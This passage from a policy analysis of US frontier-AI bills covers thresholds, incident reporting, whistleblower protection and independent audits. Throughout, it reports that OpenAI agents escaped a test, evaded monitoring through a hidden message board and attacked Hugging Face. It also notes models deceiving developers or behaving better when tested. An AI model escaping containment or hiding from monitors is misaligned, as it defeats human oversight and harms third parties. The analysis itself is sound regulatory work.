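| IVO assessment | Yes | Indirectly, through the review of company-wide governance |
| Transparency report at release | For its frontier models | No |
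| Report after losing control of a model | For its frontier models | No |
| Emergency order | For its frontier models | Not directly |

If none of a company's models exceeds the 10^26 threshold, it has no duties under the bill, even if it spends $30 billion on AI. The July text would also stop states from imposing new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting rules on such a company, because its ban on those rules covers developers of AI models in general. The three serious bills now under consideration would leave stronger state laws in place.

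The bill also makes the emergency order the only way for any federal official to stop a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Oddly, that limit doesn't protect smaller models, so the president could still try to use export controls against one, as in June.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a training threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His explanation is hard to check, because the agents that broke in belonged to OpenAI and he also says Anthropic doesn't know its rivals' training figures. If he is right, the July FRONTIER Act would not have covered the break-in either,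 because its reporting duty applies to loss of control over a frontier model, and a model below the threshold doesn't count as one.

### Who can move the line

Under the July bill, the agency could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. The Under Secretary must review all three at least once every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. Trahan's November revision may set different rules for adjusting the thresholds.

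This one-way power conflicts with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold to cover only the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year (an invented rate). An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. The first dangerous model might be above the threshold and its equally dangerous successors below it, and the agency could not lower the threshold to cover them.

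Letting an agency raise the threshold but not lower it protects small companies from an agency that wants to regulate more of them. Congress could give them similar protection and still allow decreases, for example by setting a minimum threshold.

Anthropic wants Congress to set a lower compute threshold. It described 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53, IT之家 reports, and since June it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

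David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, thinks the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, he posted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold. He argued that compliance costs would favor well-funded laboratories over small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

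His figure and Anthropic's can both be correct if some leading models are much larger than most Claude models. But a threshold set for the largest models would then miss many of the most capable ones.

Sacks has a point about startups. The DeepSeek model that exposed a weakness in California's 2024 bill used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, for less than $6 million. At that price, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $18 million, which many startups can afford. If Congress lowered only the computing threshold in the FRONTIER Act, these companies would have to file transparency and incident reports, though the billion-dollar spending test would exempt them from the audits. Adding a size test to the lowest tier would exempt them entirely. The same calculation is also a problem for Anthropic, because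 even its lower threshold would not have covered DeepSeek's model.

### Measuring ability or money instead

Legislators care about what a model can do, so a law could cover any model that tests show to have a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. Such a law would cover small but capable models without covering large but harmless ones. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it, so a developer that tests badly, or not at all, could escape the law. Tests can also be inconclusive, as Anthropic's biology tests were when they could neither confirm the danger nor rule it out. And test scores usually show that one model is better than another without showing how much more dangerous it is, which leaves legislators little basis for choosing a cutoff.

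In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. It shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a stronger model. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a developer could make a model much better at hacking without changing its loss.

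Spending is easier to verify, because companies already keep accounts and auditors check them. A law based on spending alone could cover everything a big developer builds, including its efficient models and the ones it never releases. It would have covered every Claude model that Kaplan described. But it would miss a small company with a dangerous model, and it would burden a large one that spends billions on harmless AI, such as software that recommends films. Companies would also argue about which salaries and computers count as spending on AI development.

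The FRONTIER Act combines computing and financial thresholds, but because a company must meet all of them, each added threshold narrows coverage. A law could instead use a financial threshold to select companies and a low computing threshold to select their models, which is roughly what Anthropic proposes. That would suit audits and safety frameworks, which a company needs enough staff to carry out. A small developer with a dangerous model still would not be covered unless the regulator could add individual models based on evidence of their capabilities.

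The European Union's AI Act includes such a power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. This allows corrections when the threshold misses a risky model or wrongly includes another, but it gives officials more discretion and companies less certainty.

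Companies usually keep their training figures secret, and the July bill doesn't require a developer to show that a model falls below its threshold. Congress could make every large AI company disclose how much computation it used to train each major model, including models it believes are exempt. This would add little work, since companies need those figures to plan their training.

### Models that never leave the company

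Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A law that applies only at release would not cover Anthropic's most capable model, and the company's pause on releases could widen the gap between its internal and public models.

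The July FRONTIER Act covers internal models unevenly. It requires a transparency report only when a developer "deploys" a model, meaning it makes the model available to outsiders for purposes other than development or testing. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, and must normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. IVO assessments and emergency orders also cover internal use. Developers in the lowest tier must file only incident reports for internal models, and a developer with low revenue can be in this tier even if it has spent billions on development.

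None of these duties covers how securely a company must isolate a model during tests. Such isolation failed at OpenAI in July. In August, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the bill.

### Modified, open-weight and foreign models

Developers constantly adjust their models. The FRONTIER Act would require them to publish a new transparency report when a change in how they offer a model is significant enough to call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples include a major new feature and the release of a model's weights. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more precise criteria.

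The bill is less clear about changes that other people make to a model. Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and adds a tiny amount of training. The finished model exceeds the bill's threshold because the original training run counts. A court would have to decide whether the startup has "trained" a frontier model and so become a frontier developer. Congress could resolve this by counting only the computation that each company adds.

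A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation. The bill doesn't count the large model's computation toward the small one's total, so a distilled model can gain much of the large model's ability and stay below the threshold. An emergency order, however, also covers altered copies of the banned model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, unless the Commerce Secretary decides otherwise.

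Those orders would do little about weights that are already public. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone who downloaded the weights earlier and runs them independently is probably free to continue. The law would therefore affect open-weight models mostly before their release, which is partly why some critics say licensing would end open-weight release.

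The bill plausibly covers a Chinese company that offers its model to Americans, because its definition of a frontier developer includes an entity operating in "foreign commerce". But the company would be hard to fine if it has no office or assets in the United States. An American business that downloads the model has no duties under the bill because it did not train the model, even if thousands of its customers use it. An emergency order could, however, bind an American cloud provider as a knowing partner if it hosts the model under a contract with the Chinese developer.

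To cover foreign models in practice, Congress would have to place some duties on the American companies that host or sell them. It could limit those duties to large providers, so that a business running a downloaded model for its own staff would not need a safety team like a frontier developer's.

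## Reporting requirements

A disclosure law makes a developer tell the government or the public what it is building, how it manages the dangers and what has gone wrong. It leaves most decisions about the model to the developer. The FRONTIER Act that the U.S. House received in July contains five disclosure duties. Most filings go to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

| Duty | Who files | Who receives it | Deadline |
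|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Large developers | Under Secretary, who publishes a list of names | One year after enactment, then yearly |
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | One year after enactment, with a yearly review |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | At or before each release |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Under Secretary, in confidence | 72 hours |
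| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Under Secretary, in confidence | Every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule |

A company that first qualifies as large after the law is in force gets 90 days to register and publish its framework.

### Registration

A large developer may not develop, release or run a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement lists the company's names, its U.S. offices and three contacts for officials. The bill lists no grounds for refusing a complete statement, so registration is not a license.

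A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more, and few public companies have such an owner. Anthropic would therefore have to disclose much less about its owners after its stock offering than before.

The June draft had no register, although New York and Illinois had already included one in their frontier AI bills, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. The register still omits the lowest tier, so a well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue would not be listed.

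### Frameworks and transparency reports

The bill requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and then comply with it. The framework must explain how the company:

- sets risk thresholds and tests its models against them
- uses the results to decide on release and internal use
- brings in outside assessors
- protects model weights
- responds to incidents
- makes sure its own staff follow the framework

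The reporting rules require companies only to describe their procedures. A company with weak procedures could comply by describing them accurately in a few pages, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements call for more. Those requirements are due 180 days after enactment, which would leave companies about six months to write a framework that meets them.

A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days of any significant change. This rule would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, as it did in February 2026. It would have required Anthropic to publish its reasons, which the company did anyway. Only the federal minimum and, for the very largest companies, the judgment of an IVO would limit how far a developer could weaken its promises.

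The transparency report accompanies each new or substantially changed model. Much of it is ordinary product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The important part describes the catastrophic-risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, and the role of any outsiders. But a developer in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework, so it may have no assessments to report. A startup in that tier with a dangerous model could comply by publishing only product information.

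A developer may redact published material to protect trade secrets, its safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of material it removed and why, keep that material for five years, and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons, perhaps to a few companies that defend computer networks, can delay publishing its report until a wider release if it gives the report to the government immediately.

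The bill's ban on false statements covers only those a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, while California's SB 53 also covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk made elsewhere. A developer that misdescribed its safety tests in a blog post would not violate the federal ban, though the FTC's rules on deception might apply.

### Incident reports

The June draft gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, the same as California. The July bill cut this to 72 hours, which matches New York and Illinois. Both federal texts set a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the July bill sends those reports to law enforcement. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed seven days in his AI Incident Reporting Act. His bill would let the Commerce Department choose which models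 to cover and require it to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

The July bill requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours, which is usually too little time to explain a complicated failure. But the first report needs only the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later, and the Under Secretary may require more detail by regulation. The 72 hours begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait until it is certain.

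The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer and may review reports from members of the public, who can use the same confidential channel. State attorneys general can opt in to receive copies. Starting in January 2028, Congress and the president would get an annual summary with names removed, although readers may easily guess the names because only about five companies lead the industry.

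The bill does not require a developer to tell the victim about an incident. Under the bill, if an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, the company could meet its reporting duty by telling the U.S. government without telling the Australian government.

The bill also gives the Under Secretary no power to investigate. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, points out that the office could not issue subpoenas or demand documents, so it would depend on what the developer volunteers. In aviation, a confidential desk collects reports of near misses, and the National Transportation Safety Board separately investigates crashes with subpoena power. The essay also cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the executive branch set up in 2022 to investigate major hacks. The board published a respected study of a break-in at Microsoft, but it had no subpoena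 power and was not established by statute. The government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating another attack.

Representative Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act extends the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents that a company should have known about. It also covers models that deceive their developers, as the July bill did under some conditions. The "should have known" rule fixes a weakness in the July bill, which gives companies that monitor their models badly more time to report because the 72 hours do not start until they notice an incident. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police, and most of that time would not have counted toward the July bill's deadline.

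### Would the Hugging Face break-in have been reportable?

OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train the model behind the Hugging Face agents. The table assumes that the amount exceeded the 10^26 threshold in the July bill and California's law.

| Type of incident | Known facts | July FRONTIER Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of a frontier model's weights | Agents took grading code, which is not weights | Probably not | Probably not |
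| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No | No |
| Loss of control | Agents left their test and attacked another company | Yes, on a natural reading | No, because nobody was killed or injured |
| Model deceives its developer | Agents used an unauthorized message board | Arguable | Arguable |

The third row is decisive because California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the July bill requires no harm. But the July bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could argue that it never lost control because it could still have shut the agents down. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* interprets the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, and the Canary Institute wants the sponsors to write that interpretation into the bill.

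Deception is harder to establish. The agents' use of a hidden channel counts only if they were deceiving OpenAI to get around its monitoring and this materially raised catastrophic risk. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't help OpenAI, since its test was designed to measure hacking.

The deadline depends on when OpenAI understood what had happened, but the public sequence gives a rough guide. According to the same essay, OpenAI published its account five days after Hugging Face described the attack. If OpenAI recognized its own agents from Hugging Face's announcement, the July bill would have required a report to the government two days before OpenAI's public account, while the June draft's 15-day limit would have allowed OpenAI to wait until ten days after it. Both deadlines would have been earlier if OpenAI already knew.

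The November revision could make the reporting date even earlier. The message board was operating before the attack, so a near-miss rule might have required a report when the supposedly isolated agents began to communicate. OpenAI could not have pleaded ignorance if a reasonably careful company would have noticed their communication.

Even with a much lower computing threshold, California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report of the break-in for loss of control, because the law has an injury requirement and the agents didn't physically hurt anyone. Sam McCandlish's explanation that the threshold kept the law from covering the break-in is therefore probably incomplete.

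### Employees who report danger

Employees often learn of a problem before regulators do. The June draft banned AI companies from retaliating against workers who lawfully reported violations of federal AI laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* considers this the draft's best provision because it covered the whole industry and workers could not sign the protection away. The July bill dropped it. Employees could still report through the channel open to the public, but the bill would not stop a company from firing them afterward.

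Restoring the June language would leave a gap, because a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. Staff at OpenAI reportedly raised concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in. No federal law specified how securely the company had to isolate a model during tests, so the staff might have had no violation to report. An employee in that position would have to guess whether a court would later find that a statute applied.

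Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 to close this gap. The bill would protect workers who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the failure is legal. It would also cover reports of security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology. A worker who suffers retaliation could seek reinstatement, back pay and damages.

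Companies may object that "danger" is a matter of judgment and that an employee who loses an internal argument could take it to the government. The words "substantial and specific" limit this problem. A general belief that AI is moving too fast would not qualify, but a report that a particular test environment was connected to the internet might.

California already protects some reports of danger that involve no violation, but only when the risk is catastrophic and the employee's work includes assessing or managing safety risks. An engineer who discovers a problem while working on something else may have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law. California and Illinois also require developers to tell covered employees about their rights and to give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Future of Privacy Forum did not find these duties in the June draft.

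### Measuring how much AI research AI does

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives Whitesides and Harrigan introduced in August, is meant to measure how far AI systems are taking over the work of building their successors. The government would not learn of this gradual change from incident reports, which describe sudden failures.

Besides having CAISI track the trend, the bill would require federal pre-release tests to examine directly how well a model carries out AI research on its own. Federal evaluators who asked for a developer's internal figures could also ask how the company had calculated them. A summary from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides describes this as an addition to the testing agreements between companies and the government, so a developer with no such agreement may fall outside the bill. The summary includes a power to "request" figures but mentions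 no penalty for refusing.

The calculation method matters because companies can define the same milestone in different ways. In November, Anthropic gave the public and its investors different answers about its threshold for faster AI research. Both answers could be defensible, since one was about a single model and the other about the company's overall progress, but an official who saw only one would get the wrong impression. A standard federal measure would also let officials compare developers.

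### Early experience in California and New York

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and developers soon published frameworks under it that varied widely in quality, including one from xAI that Bullock called barebones. The law requires developers to explain their approach to listed subjects but doesn't set a standard for how good the approach must be, so California may have little to enforce against a thin framework.

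Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Separating the two lets a company make public promises that go beyond its legal obligations. Breaking the voluntary policy does not necessarily break the law, so readers have to check which document contains a promise before they rely on it.

The first prominent accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. Companies that write their own rules can leave room for this defense, which a regulator could remove if it had the power to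 set minimum requirements. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not cover.

Outsiders still know very little about the incident reports because developers send them confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't have to publish its first summary until 2027. Even if developers file few reports, problems could be common, because most kinds of incident count only if they cause a lot of harm.

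New York's legislature rewrote its law to follow California's more closely. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires ownership filings, which California's law does not, and lets officials write rules. An office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, would carry out the law. The department has long experience examining companies' private records, but not testing AI models. The law does not take effect until January 2027.

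The July bill would displace these state duties. The sponsors' section-by-section summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of those the bill's preemption clause targets, though Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in force.

### What disclosure can and cannot achieve

The main argument for disclosure is that it informs the government without requiring officials to decide how a developer should build its models. AEI calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A 2024 rule requiring a particular biology test might be useless by now, while a rule requiring companies to publish whatever tests they ran would still produce information. Most large developers already write these documents, so the added cost is modest.

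*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* gives a reason to start collecting reports soon. Today's models often misbehave openly, which makes the problem easy to record. Developers train their models to stop the misbehavior they detect, and this can favor misbehavior they do not detect. If so, reports from the next few years may reveal more than reports collected later. For the same reason, a fall in reported escapes would be hard to interpret. It could mean that developers had made their models safer, or that the models had learned to try to escape only when nobody was watching.

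One objection is that disclosure becomes a box-ticking exercise. An official can confirm that a framework has a section on thresholds without learning whether the thresholds are sensible, and xAI's document suggests this is a real danger. Stronger minimum requirements would help, but they would bring back the detailed rules that disclosure was supposed to avoid.

Legal risk may also make the documents less candid. In 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Under the July bill, failing to follow a published framework is a violation that carries daily penalties, so a company's lawyers would have good reason to remove firm deadlines from the framework and admissions from later reports. Confidential filing and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduce this pressure without removing it. Aviation goes further, since a pilot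 who promptly reports a near miss can usually avoid punishment for it. Congress could offer AI developers similar protection for prompt reports of minor incidents, while keeping penalties for concealment and serious harm.

The most serious limitation is that a developer can comply fully without fixing the problem it reports. The July bill's incident rules require it to tell the Under Secretary if it loses control of a model, but not to fix the cause before running the model again. The Under Secretary does not have to pass the report on to the Commerce Secretary, the only official who could issue an emergency order. Only the very largest developers would have an IVO with a duty to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, who could still decide to do nothing.

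## Independent audits

An official who reads a developer's reports has to trust the developer's account of its own work. An outside auditor can check that account, but "audit" can refer to three jobs. For example, a company's safety framework might say that it will ask each new model 100 questions about dangerous viruses and hold back any model that answers more than 20 correctly. A compliance audit checks whether the company asked the questions and held back the models that exceeded the limit. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the questions and the limit would catch a dangerous model. In a model test, the auditor tests the model directly to find out whether it can help someone make a virus.

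A company with a poor framework can easily pass a compliance audit, as xAI might with its barebones one. Anthropic would also have passed after dropping its pledge to pause, because it changed the rule before having to follow it. But Anthropic could have failed for finishing a round of tests three days late.

| Law or proposal | What the outsider mainly checks | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
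| Illinois's law | Compliance | Auditors the company hires |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Compliance | Auditors the company hires |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Adequacy | Licensed IVOs; the company chooses in the July text, the government assigns in the November revision |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Adequacy and model safety | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| MONITOR Act | Model safety, before release | IVOs |
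| SAFE AI Act | Model safety, before internal use | Government evaluators inside the company |

The Joint Commitment requires companies to hire auditors to examine both models and controls, but it gives the auditors no standard to apply.

### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

Every large developer would need a compliance audit each year. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the auditor to describe each material departure from the framework and the developer's reason for it, and to judge whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. The developer must give the auditor unredacted records, though it may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

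Only the very largest developers would need an IVO. To get a license, an applicant must show the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security that it is independent of the AI industry. It must also submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks and methods it will use, and how it will keep them up to date
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them
- the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors

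The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its methods become obsolete, its independence is compromised, or models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected. The last ground does not apply if the IVO had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to put problems in writing.

The IVO works continuously. The developer must give it prompt access to unredacted records, staff and computer systems, and the IVO must disclose any material limit on that access. It reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that is enough. By day 30, the developer must send the government a summary that includes the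 IVO's opinion. If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must report that within seven days. If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

The July text gives the government little power over inadequate safeguards until a catastrophe is imminent. The government can seek up to $1 million a day from a developer that hires no IVO, withholds records or misrepresents its response. But the bill has no penalty for a developer that answers the IVO's recommendations on time and declines to follow them. An IVO could report every six months that a company's defenses against theft of its model weights were too weak, and the company could lawfully leave them unchanged. Bullock had found the same gap in the June draft and doubted that the agency could safely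 fill it by regulation, because courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language.

The standard is also awkward to apply, because an IVO must decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. People who know how to test whether a model can help someone make bioweapons have no special skill at estimating the value of future medicines. An IVO that estimates the benefits generously could accept a great deal of risk.

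### The November changes

Representative Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The revision guarantees IVOs access, has the government assign them to developers, and requires them to recommend corrections. It also lets federal officials order a company to make corrections.

The corrective orders matter most for enforcement. They let the government act on a serious weakness that falls short of an emergency, and so supply part of the missing middle of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions. But the revised bill sets no standard that the agency could show a company had missed. An order may therefore rest largely on the IVO's professional judgment and the company's own framework, which would make it harder to defend in court.

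Government assignment deals with a different problem, which is that a company able to choose its auditor can choose a lenient one.

### Why an auditor goes easy on its client

Competition for clients can make auditors lenient even without bribes. Suppose two firms can do the same audit. When results are unclear, one always demands another month of tests, while the other usually accepts the developer's explanation. A month's delay could cost a frontier developer far more than the whole audit fee, so it will tend to hire the more lenient firm. The strict firm then has to relax its standards or leave the business. Within a firm, too, a partner who keeps a client happy is likely to do better than one who loses it.

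Auditors' financial dependence on their clients is a worse problem in frontier AI because the market is so small. If five developers each need an auditor and four firms compete for the work, most of those firms will have a single client. A financial audit firm can survive losing one difficult client, but an AI auditor with a single client would lose all of its frontier audit work.

The July FRONTIER Act forbids a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. Those rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

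Illinois's law offers even less protection. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but no generally accepted standards for auditing frontier AI exist yet, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write them. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, with only the possibility of a later lawsuit to discourage rubber-stamping. He attributes this to a state government's lack of capacity to run a complicated technical program for companies based elsewhere, not to the drafting. The FRONTIER Act uses very similar wording for its yearly compliance audit, and it orders detailed rules for IVOs but not for the auditors who perform it.

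Anthropic's draft bill would extend the problem to assessments of the models themselves. According to Hashim, evaluators could certify their own qualifications, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. He quotes Bullock's prediction that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft has better provisions than the July FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. But a company could choose a self-certified evaluator to check whether it had met them.

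Supporters of private verification think competition can instead improve it. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". He argues that legislators cannot write detailed rules fast enough, while rival verifiers can keep improving their methods. Competition could have this effect if customers, insurers or the government reward the verifier that finds the most problems. It is less likely to if the developer is the only buyer.

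Verifiers are also hard to hold accountable for outcomes when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. A lax verifier could keep its license for many years because no catastrophe had happened yet. The July bill also protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection has a practical rationale, since few firms would risk billions of dollars in damages to earn an audit fee. But it removes most of the threat of lawsuits, which Bullock regards as the main restraint on Illinois's auditors, so the threat of losing a license would have to restrain IVOs instead.

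### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor selection comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories with a high potential to pollute already had to get regular environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

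The researchers took 473 factories and randomly selected about half for a new system. The others went on hiring auditors as before. The new system made these changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not shop for a friendly one.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for taking proper measurements.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and repeated the same measurements. These visits are known as back-checks.
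- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some were invented.

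Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly only where the new rules applied. This is good evidence that the rules changed auditors' behavior rather than attracting more honest people.

Factories under the new system then polluted less. A separate survey at the end of the experiment found their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. The average reduction was modest, but it came mostly from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator saved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

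### How far Gujarat's lesson carries over

The experiment is strong evidence against letting a developer choose its own auditor. An AI company has the same motive as a factory to prefer a lenient auditor, and far more money at stake. The size of the effect would probably be different for AI companies, because Gujarat's auditors often invented readings, and a well-known American firm might have more to lose by doing so. The researchers also introduced several changes together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from random assignment and how much from central payment or back-checks.

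Congress could copy the whole Gujarat package. The agency could charge developers a fee, pay the IVOs itself at a fixed rate and assign them at random. The November revision includes government assignment, which probably removes most of a company's leverage over its IVO even if the company still pays it, provided the company cannot negotiate the amount. Both versions would benefit from routine back-checks like those in Gujarat, where auditors knew that engineers might repeat any of their readings. The July text lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but leaves it to the Under Secretary to decide when.

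A back-check is much simpler for a chimney than for an AI model. Two competent engineers who measure a chimney's emissions on the same day should get similar numbers, and the law sets the limit. AI evaluators who are equally competent may give a model different prompts, tools and amounts of computing power, and honestly reach opposite conclusions. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Better incentives will make an evaluator report what it finds, but the evaluator also needs to know what to look for.

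The improvement in Gujarat's air also depended on a regulator that could punish the violations auditors found. Without the November bill's corrective orders, or similar powers, honest audits of AI developers might produce accurate reports without changing how the developers behave.

### Too few auditors, no settled tests

The Institute for Security and Technology examined the audit provisions in OpenAI's June blueprint and concluded that much of what they depend on does not exist. There is no certified body of assessors, and evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or a model's ability to improve itself. The methods for evaluating cyber and weapons risks are also unsettled. The institute warns that a law can require, in one sentence, institutions that take several years to build.

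The July FRONTIER Act allows 180 days to write the licensing rules. For comparison, the institute notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident. The IVO requirement would begin later still, a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that has room for a client. If no applicant qualifies, it would never begin. Congress would at least learn of a shortage, because the Government Accountability Office, its investigative arm, would report each year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

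It is hard to require both independence and expertise of auditors, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a frontier developer, hold its shares or hope to work for one later. A strict independence rule would exclude much of this small field, while a loose one would license auditors with close ties to developers. The bill leaves the strictness of the rule to regulation. It also lets an IVO subcontract specialized work, so a general audit firm could hire a few outside biologists or security testers, but the subcontractors must meet the same conflict rules.

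Compliance audits could still start soon. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, on time and with the staff it said it would use, takes ordinary audit skills and good access to records. Adequacy assessments need more expert judgment, and the science often can't support a conclusion that a model is safe, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. If a law required outsiders to certify models as safe in its first year, they often couldn't justify doing so.

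### Government evaluators instead of a market

The government evaluators that Hashim and colleagues describe in the SAFE AI Act would not have a private auditor's conflict of interest. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a separate proposal, also calls for examiners inside AI developers, modeled on federal oversight of major banks and nuclear plants. It cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories to oversee the work as it happens. Federal agencies and national laboratories would first write a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level, to give the examiners definite standards to check against.

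An evaluator who works inside the company can see a test while the company is still planning it. This might have helped at OpenAI in July, whose supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages before they attacked Hugging Face. An auditor who visited once a year would most likely have learned of the attack afterward.

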